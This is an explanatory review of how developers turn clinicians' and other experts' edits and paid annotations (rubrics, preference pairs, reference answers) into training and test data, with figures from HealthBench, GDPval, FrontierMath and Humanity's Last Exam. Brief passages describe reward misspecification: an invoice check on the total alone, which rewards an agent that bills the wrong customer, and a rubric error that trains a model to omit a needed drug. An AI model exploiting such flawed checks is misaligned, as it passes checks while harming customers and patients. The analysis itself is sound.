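# Experts' Corrections in AI Tools and Paid Expert Annotation as Training Data

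## How experts' judgement is used to train and test AI models

Companies that build AI models for medicine, law, engineering and science depend on people who practise those professions to judge what makes a good answer. They pay specialists to write and grade examples, or they record how specialists correct an AI tool's output during ordinary work.

The same doctor can supply both corrections to an AI tool's work and paid annotations. Suppose a language model drafts her patient's discharge summary, which tells the family doctor what happened in hospital. She deletes a blood thinner that the team stopped on the third day, adds a blood test due next week, and signs the summary. The software keeps the draft and the signed version. A month later, a company that trains models pays her by the hour to write an exemplary summary of another case and a list of criteria for grading other summaries.

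Clinicians who use AI documentation tools routinely revise the drafts before these enter the patient's record, and their edits accumulate as a by-product (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026, *Actionable Feedback*). *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) describes a public hospital where a model drafts thousands of notes a day, and clinicians accept or edit the text before saving it. Clinicians do need to read the drafts. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing whether a physician or the model had written them. They trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.

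### Three ways to train on a judgement

A model that has only learned to predict text can continue a medical note plausibly and still be of little use to the person who signs it. Post-training, the training that follows, aims to make the model useful and correct on tasks. Its three main methods are imitation of examples, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning. Developers often apply them in that order, as *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that one version of that model used about 2.3 million examples to imitate, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Two other language models wrote the 2.3 million examples. Specialists' work on that scale would be very expensive, so developers have reason to save it for tasks where a model's answer isn't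 good enough.

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, is the simplest method. The developer collects requests paired with good answers and adjusts the model to make each successive piece of a good answer more probable. The good answer can be the summary the doctor wrote for the company or the one she signed at work.

Learning from preferences requires less work from the specialist, who only has to mark the better of two answers to the same request. Training on this preference pair makes the marked answer more probable relative to the other. This suits work in which a specialist can recognise a good answer faster than she can write one. Her edit at the hospital yields such a pair without anyone asking for it, since she evidently preferred the signed version to the draft. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) derive a training objective for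 each of three ways to interpret an edit: as an answer to imitate, as a preference pair, and as a penalty that grows with the amount of editing.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and training shifts the model towards the answers with higher scores. Such training uses hundreds of thousands of attempts, too many for a specialist to grade, so she usually writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. An LLM judge, a language model that grades in place of a person, then applies the rubric to every attempt. The doctor's rubric might award 10 points for the reason for admission and 6 for the blood test due next week, and deduct 8 for listing any drug the team had stopped. Nagar and colleagues divide an answer's points by the sum of the positive points and keep the result between 0 and 1. A summary that gets the first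 two items right but still lists the blood thinner therefore earns (10 + 6 − 8) / 16 = 0.5. The model is trained on this score without being shown the rubric.

Graded scores matter because of how the usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, works. It compares each answer with the model's other attempts at the same request:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

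A model learns nothing from a request if all its attempts earn the same reward. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail eight attempts in a row 43% of the time. With a pass-or-fail reward, it therefore often learns nothing from the hardest requests. A rubric can still score some failed attempts higher than others.

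Their remedy requires specialists only to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The team turns the explanations into four weighted criteria, and an LLM judge applies these throughout training once its scores agree with the specialists'. Combined with an automatic measure of search quality, this reward gave differing scores in 44% of the groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. The work was motivated by financial search at the investment company Vanguard, but the experiment used Natural Questions, a public set of general questions with known answers, so it shows how the method works without testing the value of financial expertise.

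Similar training material can produce different results depending on the method. Nagar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate reference answers about hospital patients, and its score on their test fell from 75.3% to 52.4% because it had learned to give one short answer where the rubric rewarded a full account. Reinforcement learning on the same data brought the score to 78.0%. A weaker starting model rose from 27.0% to 52.9% with imitation and to 63.4% with reinforcement learning. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap on HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by physicians. A model scored 20.4% after imitating expert answers and 34.8% after training on the physicians' rubrics. Both tests grade by rubric, which favours a model trained on rubrics, so the true difference is probably smaller. Gunjal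 and colleagues also work at Scale AI, which sells annotation.

Experience at the hospital supports this. Before they turned to rubrics, Nagar and colleagues had trained models on the hospital's notes using imitation and preference pairs. These models reliably learned the drafting style but kept falling short on passages that require reasoning, such as the assessment and the plan.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, sort training methods by whether the model learns from its own current text or from outside text. Imitation and most preference learning use outside text, which can show the model things it would rarely have written. Reinforcement learning uses the model's current attempts, so it addresses the mistakes the model actually makes. A log of corrections may lack this second advantage. Each correction starts from the model's own draft, but the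 model may have changed by the time a developer trains on the log, and Zhao and colleagues count text from an earlier version as outside text.

### Where no program can check the answer

Training on some tasks does not require consulting an expert. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or run software against its tests, and return a pass or a fail. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a training recipe in which a fixed rule replaces a grader trained on human preferences.

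A doctor's decision is hard to test because the doctor chooses before the consequences are visible, several options usually look reasonable, and the patient's later history shows only how the chosen one turned out. Nagar and colleagues partly addressed this by cutting off the record of each hospital stay at some point, giving the model in training only the record up to then, and having another model write a question and a rubric from what the care team did next. They excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years so that they could treat the team's actions as examples of good care. This is a proxy, since patients sometimes do well despite a poor decision. Four physicians reviewed the rubric criteria and judged 89% of them relevant.

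Testing a research plan by carrying it out is slow and expensive, and in medicine often infeasible. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers can find faults in a plan before anyone runs it. The team had a language model extract a research goal and ten criteria from each of several thousand published papers, then trained a model on them. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals.

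That result qualifies the claim that open-ended tasks need experts. The tasks need expert judgement, which somebody may already have written down in a paper or a patient's record. The judgement still has to come from somewhere. In the HealthBench experiment, rubrics that a model wrote with a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics it wrote without one. Developers have most reason to consult a specialist when nobody has yet written down the judgement they need.

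The two kinds of task are also less distinct than the examples suggest. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in mathematics that penalises spurious reasoning steps a pass-or-fail check would have missed.

### Training data and test data

Developers also need experts to find out whether the training worked, and evaluation data has different requirements from training data. Training data should be plentiful and cover the range of cases the model will meet. Individual errors in it do limited harm as long as they are not all biased in the same direction. Goel and colleagues accept imperfect scores from their automatic grader for this reason. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this tolerance for errors on medical, legal and financial tasks. Models trained with low-cost LLM judges scored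 on average 1 to 3 points lower than those trained with the best judge they tried, and the estimated grading cost was about 99% lower than for their most expensive procedure. These results call for caution because the authors work for Handshake AI, which has a commercial interest in the matter, and because the reference judges were strong language models.

Test data can tolerate fewer errors than training data. If the answer key is wrong, a model loses marks for a correct answer, and when several models score near the top, a few such items can decide their ranking. Test items must also stay secret, because a model trained on them may remember the answers. Goel and colleagues drew one of their test sets from papers dated August and September 2025, after the models they studied were released, and reserved their experts' 225 hours of work for the final evaluation. Nagar and colleagues split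 their data by hospital admission so that no stay appeared in both the training and test sets.

The summaries the doctor signs are useful for training because they accumulate by the thousand. They make weak test answers because she started from the model's draft and may have left in phrases she would never have written. The software supplier may also have already trained on them. The rubric she is paid to write can be used in a test, provided the company keeps it out of training.

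### The two sources defined

Paid expert annotation consists of examples, grades, rubrics or test tasks that qualified specialists produce under contract for a model's developer. An expert correction is a change, objection or rejection that a specialist makes to an AI tool's output while doing their own work. The specialist is not paid for the feedback, though they may be paid for the work itself, as when a hospital pays a doctor to treat patients. The correction reaches the developer through a usage log, which records the tool's inputs and outputs and what the user did next.

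Correcting a tool's output and annotating for pay can involve identical edits, but experts do them for different reasons. Misra and colleagues observe that users edit because they need the result, whereas annotators compare answers because they were hired to. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), two physicians corrected 100 model-written discharge summaries until they found them clinically acceptable, while the researchers recorded the time. No patient needed these summaries, so the work belongs with annotation, even though a research team rather than a developer commissioned it.

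In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians also revised accounts of 100 hospital stays to meet a set standard. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the text written by other physicians. A doctor who has many summaries to sign in one evening may well change less, so such figures are a poor guide to the edits a usage log would contain.

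A physician whom a developer pays to rate stored conversations between a chatbot and its users is doing paid annotation, even though the conversations are real, because she works for the developer and the conversations are only the material she rates. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar practice. More than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria. OpenAI says that the examples reflect real use, but it doesn't say whether they come from users' conversations or whether it pays the physicians.

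The other case is a lawyer who clicks thumbs-down on a draft clause and writes her own, without being paid for the feedback. This is an expert correction, but a limited one, because the click records that she objected and not why. The developer can also use it as expert feedback only if they can tell that she is a lawyer. A tool inside her firm's system can confirm this from her login, but in a general chatbot her click may look the same as any other user's.

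Corrections logged in AI tools and paid annotations can be compared on accuracy, selection, permission and cost. Accuracy includes both whether the expert was right and whether the model could have known better, since a doctor may have added a result she heard over the telephone. Selection determines which experts and cases enter the data. A company chooses the cases it pays for, while a log covers only work for which somebody used the tool and shows only the faults that person noticed. When a company commissions the work, a contract usually settles permission, but a signed summary contains a patient's history, and the doctor may have no right to share it. Corrections carry no fee, but sorting them still takes expert time. Jeong and colleagues drew on a pool of 11 nurse practitioners to check 25 edits simulated by a language model. They spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgements, or 18 minutes each.

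## What developers buy from paid experts and how often it is wrong

Developers buy much of their expert judgement from data vendors, companies that recruit specialists, set them tasks, and check and deliver the results. The results range from a single question with its answer to a working copy of an office's software, and the harm a mistake does depends on the kind of result.

### The products

The simplest product is a hard request with a reference answer that an expert considers correct. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, writes requests after work for Mercor, a vendor in San Francisco. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes one of her tasks, in which the model has to write the social and developmental history of a primary-school pupil who needs an individual education plan. The file contains notes of interviews with the parents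 and the child, school records and a medical report. The case is fictional, so its author controls what the model can see, and a bad answer can't be blamed on a missing fact. But the answer also can't be checked against what happens to a real family.

A preference judgement combines everything the expert noticed, including appearance, into one verdict. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare work by several models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. A developer who trained on the verdicts alone would have rewarded both appearance and accuracy without knowing how much of each. The researchers could distinguish the two because they had asked the professionals to justify each choice in writing.

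Developers use rubrics for tasks that no program can check. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write strict, comprehensive standards for their own work.

Vendors also build simulated work environments for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by operating software. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). An agent can send a wrong invoice there without harming a customer, but somebody who knows the work still has to decide what counts as a finished job. If the check covers only the invoice's total, an agent that bills the wrong customer for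 the right amount gets full marks and learns to work that way.

The last product is the held-out test, a set of tasks that the developer keeps out of training. For business customers, Mercor builds a test based on the customer's own standards and uses the results as the starting point for post-training. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes contractors who write scoring guides that developers use both to train models and to evaluate them. If the same guide is used for both, a rising score may only mean that the model has learned the guide, including its mistakes.

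### One rubric from advertisement to reward

凤凰网 follows a former content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya, through a rubric project. A LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer called Melvin asked specific questions about her CV. A few weeks later Mercor offered her work. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

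Katya joined several hundred people who had already started. Each wrote a request that a user might send to a chatbot, an ideal answer, and then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. A task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya which company had ordered the work or what it was for. The project stopped two days after she started.

This way of working has two weaknesses even when everyone is competent and careful. The criteria come from one ideal answer, so a good answer that takes a different approach can lose points. Also, a rubric author who doesn't know what the tool is for has to guess who will read its answers. A physician would write a different rubric for a tool that serves patients than for one that serves surgeons.

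A task can go through several rounds of review before it is accepted. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues combined automated screening with at least three human reviews of every task, and five on average. Reviewers wrote detailed comments, and the task was revised before the next review.

During training, the LLM judge applies any mistake in the rubric to every attempt the model makes. The doctor's rubric for a discharge summary deducted 8 of 16 possible points for listing a drug that the team had stopped. If the team restarted the blood thinner on the fifth day and the doctor overlooked this, an otherwise correct summary would earn 0.5 for listing the drug and 1 for omitting it. If half of the model's attempts list the drug, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the correct summaries get an advantage of −1 and the faulty ones +1. Training then pushes the model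 to leave out a drug that the patient needs. The same oversight in a reference answer would have given the model only one bad example to imitate.

### How far physicians agree on a rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best source on how experts apply rubrics, because OpenAI released physicians' individual verdicts. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations cover seven themes, and the physicians' rubrics grade the answers on five dimensions.

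*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the part of the data in which physicians graded answers. Each case pairs one answer in a conversation with one of 34 shared criteria, and physicians judged whether the answer met the criterion. In all, 186 physicians gave 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts on 29,511 cases, and nearly every case had exactly two graders.

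The graders disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. This figure makes agreement look better than it is, because physicians answered yes 77% of the time. Two people answering yes at random that often would agree on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). OpenAI's own figures for agreement between physicians are lower, at 55% to 75%, the same range as its figures for agreement between physicians and a model.

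Borgohain and Mariathas then traced the sources of the variation in verdicts. A physician's general strictness or leniency accounted for only 2.4% of it, the choice of criterion for 15.8%, and the particular case for the remaining 81.8%. When they removed the votes of seven physicians who stood out from the rest, the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points, so a vendor would do little to reduce disagreement by dropping its harshest and most generous graders.

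Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over the borderline ones. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since there is little room for a split on a criterion that almost everyone considers met. The pattern was weaker but remained after the researchers corrected for this. Buyers don't need a physician to reject an obviously bad answer, so the judgements worth paying for are the borderline ones, on which physicians agree least.

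GDPval, also from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks drawn from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations. A task takes an experienced professional seven hours on average. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared finished pieces without knowing who or what had made them, taking over an hour per comparison on average. The graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

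These tasks are tidier than the work they came from. Each request gives the full context, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that require proprietary software, personal data, extensive tacit knowledge or conversations with other people, and usage logs contain plenty of such work.

### A market with few large buyers

Mercor announced on 10 November 2026 that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its valuation in October 2025 was about $10 billion (CNA, 2026). Some of the money goes to employees who sold their shares, but Mercor hasn't disclosed how much.

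NDTV quotes Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, as claiming that gross annualised revenue has reached $3 billion. Foody also put gross sales for the latest month at $250 million, which multiplied by twelve gives $3 billion. The annualised figure is therefore a projection from a very good month, and the company has not yet earned that much in a year.

Gross revenue also includes the money Mercor passes on to its contractors. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (August 2026) put these payments at more than $4 million a day to 30,000 people, or about $120 million a month. Annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June, or about $167 million a month. On those numbers, contractors received roughly 70% of what customers paid. This estimate is crude because it compares August payments with June revenue. Revenue was growing fast, so the true share in August may have been lower.

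Most of the demand seems to come from a few laboratories. Foody counts more than 100 customers, but that count doesn't include how much each one spends. Jai Das, whose firm Sapphire Ventures invested in the November round, told Riley that frontier AI laboratories have been the main buyers of such data so far. The headline of The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* supports this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all been customers. Foody's (2026) *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* presents the new funding as a way to reach ordinary businesses, which suggests that Mercor would like to depend less on the laboratories.

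Three other vendors work on a comparable scale. Scale AI was worth about $29 billion when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. Forbes values Surge AI at about $24 billion. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates, and its gross annualised revenue from AI training has risen to nearly $1 billion, according to two people who spoke to The Information.

### Errors in expert-written tests

Strict non-disclosure agreements make it hard for outsiders to check what these companies deliver. But outsiders can check tests that experts wrote for publication or for independent evaluators, and two such checks found far more errors than the tests' creators had expected.

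FrontierMath is a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. The research organisation Epoch AI produced it with funding from OpenAI. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and other mathematicians reviewed each one for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Later, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed, to be on the safe side, that 10% had errors.

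Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then began to check the flags. The version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

The 42% may include smaller faults than the 5% did, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is hard to explain by definitions alone. The second reviewers were as qualified as the first and presumably read the solutions similarly, and a reader following a plausible argument can miss the same step its author missed.

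The other check concerned *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 questions written by subject experts across dozens of fields. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) explains that one of FutureHouse's agents compared the official answers with published research, and independent specialists also assessed them. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on how one interpreted the question.

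FutureHouse had an interest in showing what its agent could do, and chemistry and biology are only part of the exam. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, rechecked a health-focused subset and reported that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% on a stricter count.

Ríos traces the errors to the creators' rule of accepting a question only if the leading models of the time failed it. This rule selects for wrong official answers as well as for difficulty, because a model that gives the true answer is marked as failing when the official answer is wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong official answer, and the models can solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The rule discards the 760 sound questions that the models solve and keeps the other 190 along with all 50 faulty ones. The error rate rises from 5% of the submissions to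 50 / 240, or 21%, of the finished test. This effect grows as models improve.

### What the audits imply for training data

These audits show that qualified people can produce many wrong answers and that their colleagues can approve them. They don't give an error rate for the training data that developers buy. That rate could be higher or lower than the published figures. Test authors look for questions at the limit of what specialists know, where mistakes are common. A doctor who writes an exemplary discharge summary is doing something she does every week, so her error rate may be much lower. But well-known tests attract auditors, while nobody outside the two companies will ever audit a private delivery of 20,000 rubrics, so more errors may remain in it.

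The selection effect carries over most directly. Developers want requests that their model can't yet handle. If a developer pays only for requests that the model fails, it applies the same rule as the exam, and wrong answers will accumulate in the data it buys.

Wrong official answers will also be concentrated on questions the model answered correctly. If every attempt gives the true answer, all of them are marked wrong and the model learns nothing. But if one attempt happens to give the official wrong answer, it gets the only reward in the group, and training moves the model towards that answer.

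The error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of harm. The experiments with cheap LLM judges suggested that training can tolerate many scattered errors, but the filter produces errors that all contradict what the model already knows.

### Why paid experts get it wrong

Hourly pay is a plausible cause of errors, because a contractor earns as much for a careless hour as for a careful one. Mercor uses time-tracking software to make sure contractors are working during the hours they bill, a spokeswoman said in an article carried by Mint. This protects customers from paying for idle time, but it doesn't detect a bad criterion written by a doctor who worked the whole hour.

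The conditions of the work probably matter more. After her first project vanished, Katya accepted the next one at once, although the introductory call began 45 minutes after she signed, at half past six on a Sunday evening. She graded conversations until she had to sleep. El Cronista describes a hospital physician who works 50 to 60 hours a week on night shifts and about 10 more for Mercor on her days off. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) counts full-time employees with side jobs among the regular workforce. These accounts don't measure the effect on accuracy, but most people would not want a tired doctor to set the standard for thousands of training attempts. The usual safeguard is review by a second person, which offers less protection if the reviewer works under the same conditions.

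Time limits affect reviewers as well as authors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. GDPval's three or more reviews per task are a serious attempt to do better, but the number of reviews measures only effort, and FrontierMath shows how much can get past expert review. The checks with the best record in these cases were by FutureHouse and Epoch AI, which both used a machine to search for suspicious answers and had people judge what it found. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted version of Humanity's Last Exam. Vendors could do the same before delivery, but it would take more expert hours.

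Some contractors have an AI model do the grading. The Mercor spokeswoman said the company has caught people using AI to critique AI, and she gave this as another reason for the tracking software. Mercor also requires a small percentage of applicants to share their screens during the interview. She didn't say how many people had been caught, and that number wouldn't show how many went undetected.

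Comparing a suspect's grades with those of colleagues is unlikely to reveal that they came from a model. On GDPval the automated grader agreed with professionals only 5 points less often than they agreed with each other, and on HealthBench there was no clear gap. A contractor who pastes in a model's verdicts will therefore look like a colleague with slightly unusual opinions, which is presumably why vendors monitor contractors' screens. The customer pays a specialist's rate for grades it could have generated itself, and the new model learns the old one's blind spots from grades attributed to a physician. Epoch AI, by contrast, used AI openly and had people check the flags.

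Ambiguous questions account for some of the disagreement. Physicians had sorted HealthBench's conversations by whether they lacked necessary information or were unclearly worded, and by whether medicine had no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information or unclear wording multiplied the odds of a split between graders by 2.55. If graders split on 20% of clear cases, they would split on 39% of unclear ones. Medical uncertainty made almost no difference (a factor of 1.01), possibly because physicians who know the evidence is thin can still agree on whether an answer includes that caveat.

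Vendors should probably add the missing facts before anyone starts grading, since this is one of the few causes of disagreement they can remove. The repeated revisions in GDPval serve this purpose, among others. It is uncertain how much adding the facts would help, because Borgohain and Mariathas compared existing conversations and did not rewrite any. The unclear cases also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

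The remaining disagreements are between experts who understand the question, and stricter recruitment has a limited effect on them. GDPval required at least four years in the occupation, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and its graders still disagreed on 29% of comparisons. Physicians who graded HealthBench answers in their apparent specialty agreed no more often than others, although the researchers had to infer those specialties and consider this a weak test.

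A vendor can also ask more people to grade each answer. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. With two graders, as in nearly all of HealthBench, a vote can't settle a disagreement. Voting also assumes that a right verdict exists. Where two schools of practice differ, the majority verdict reflects which school the vendor recruited more of, and a model trained on the result will treat the minority's practice as an error.

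Experts disagree in their ordinary work as well as in annotation. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading slides agreed on 75% of breast biopsies and on 48% of the borderline ones. Doctors who edit discharge summaries differ in the same way, but the log will usually contain only one doctor's version, so a developer who reads it can't tell whether a colleague would have left the sentence alone.

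## What an expert's correction records and how it becomes training data

A usage log records how one doctor reacted to a draft, and the form of her reaction limits what a developer can learn from it. She can sign the draft unchanged, discard it, rate it, ask for another, object to it in words, edit it or replace it with her own text. The developer learns least from a signature alone and most from an edit or a rewrite, and the order of the reactions in between is only approximate.

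### From a signature to a rewrite

Acceptance shows that the doctor was willing to sign the draft. It doesn't show whether she thought the draft was excellent or merely good enough, and it gives the developer no better version to learn from.

An unedited passage is harder to interpret than a correction, because the doctor may have approved it, been in a hurry or missed the fault. This also applies to the sentences left alone in a heavily edited note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians in California who used an AI scribe, a tool that drafts notes from a recording of the consultation. The physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%, so an untouched sentence is weaker evidence of approval from the first than from the second.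 *For the record*, a review of voice-based documentation tools, points out that omissions are especially hard to spot, since the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Omissions were also the most common error in the California trial, where physicians reported them in 18% of the drafts they assessed. That figure includes only the omissions they noticed.

A doctor who rejects a draft didn't think it was worth repairing. She may have found a dangerous error, or she may be able to write a new reply faster than she can correct the draft. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live trials seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients, and the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. A developer who sees only that a doctor discarded a draft can't tell whether the reason was its length or its content.

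A rating can also record how serious a fault is. The California physicians marked whether a draft contained misplaced information, an omission, invented information or bias, and scored each fault's possible harm from 0 to 5. Each of the four items scores 1 − 0.2 × severity, so a draft whose only fault is an omission of severity 4 scores 3.2 out of 4. The score doesn't show how to repair the draft, and rating is an extra task. The physicians completed only 356 of the roughly 620 forms requested, even though the form took a median of 38 seconds and they had agreed to fill it in and received regular reminders.

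Experts using a chat window can also repeat a request or object in words. Repeating a request suggests that the first answer wasn't useful, but the request may have been unclear, or the user may want a second version to compare. An objection is more specific. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, distinguish three levels of detail: the user can say only that the answer is wrong, name the problem, or explain how to fix it. A lawyer might write "no", "the notice period is wrong" or "the notice period should be 60 days".

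Their experiments used ordinary chat conversations, but the same mechanism applies to experts. They asked models to improve faulty answers with and without the user's comment. On real conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the comment and 89% with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. The large model could find most faults by itself, so the comment helped with the rest. Some comments may apply only to the user who made them, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. An automated check classed 47.9% of the comments as applying to everyone who asks the same question.

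Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had found less benefit. Using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute such results largely to the LLM judges that compare the answers. When only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it in just 34% of the large model's cases. That figure is uncertain because another model decided whether the problem was fixed, and on real conversations its decisions agreed only weakly with a human's. On answers the researchers had deliberately corrupted, where this check was much more reliable, the judge preferred the repaired answer 55% of the time. Even 55% is poor for a developer who wants an LLM judge to sort experts' objections, because the judge is least reliable on faults the model couldn't find on its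 own.

An expert's edit shows what was wrong and how the expert fixed it. Jeong and colleagues divide edits into atomic edits, the smallest changes they can attribute to a single intention. If a doctor corrects a drug and adds a blood test in the same sentence, she has made two atomic edits. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders examined notes from 200 consultations. Changes to orders, such as procedures and laboratory tests, were the most common (40.0%), and changes of style were rare (7.2%).

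The edited text doesn't include the reason for the change. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Twenty-five mentioned billing, legal or evidential requirements, and 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out, as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. A developer who finds that edit in a log can't tell whether the evidence was weak or the doctor wanted legal protection.

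A full rewrite gives the developer a complete answer by the expert, but it makes the draft's faults harder to locate because when little of the draft survives, particular changes can't be matched to particular faults. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* includes a 103-word draft to a patient with knee and elbow pain. The physician sent a 59-word reply instead, and may have objected to the draft's content, its tone or only its length.

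### Three ways to use an edit

Research on edits uses a common notation. The context x is everything the model received, such as the patient's record and the instructions. The model's draft is y, and the version the doctor signs is y′. If she changes nothing, y′ = y. The notation also covers a programmer's changes to suggested code.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced this setting. In each round, the model writes a draft, the user edits it, and the edit adds a penalty that grows with its size. The aim is to keep the total penalty low. Misra and colleagues analysed three ways to interpret an edit, all of which start from a log of such rounds.

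Imitation treats y′ as the right answer:

loss = −log π(y′ | x)

Here π(y′ | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the signed version y′ given the context x. The draft y is not used.

Preference learning treats y′ as better than y without assuming that it is good. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )

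The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The first fraction therefore measures how much more probable training has made the signed version, and the second measures the same for the draft. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the doctor prefers y′. The constant β sets how much a given shift counts. When β is high, a small shift is enough to make the loss low, which keeps the model close to its starting point.

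Before training, both fractions are 1 and their logarithms are 0, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of y′ and halves that of y. With β = 0.5, the scaled difference between the logarithms is 0.69, so σ rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41. The loss depends only on this difference, so it also falls when both versions become less probable, provided the draft's probability falls by a larger factor.

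The third method treats the size of the edit as a cost:

c = Δ(y, y′)

Δ is usually the smallest number of words, or pieces of words, to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft y into the corrected version y′. The developer first trains a separate model to predict Δ from the context and the draft. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the drafting model to write texts with a low predicted Δ, with a penalty for moving far from the reference model.

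The method also determines what the model learns when the doctor changes nothing. Imitation uses the draft as an example to copy, and the cost method gives it a perfect score. DPO provides no training signal, because the two terms in its loss are identical and cancel.

### When each method should work

Misra and colleagues assume that users tend to turn worse answers into better ones, more reliably when the difference in quality is larger. They also assume that every edit has at least probability γ of producing the ideal answer. When a doctor adds something the model could not have known, the ideal answer no longer depends on x alone, so real logs will fit these assumptions only in part.

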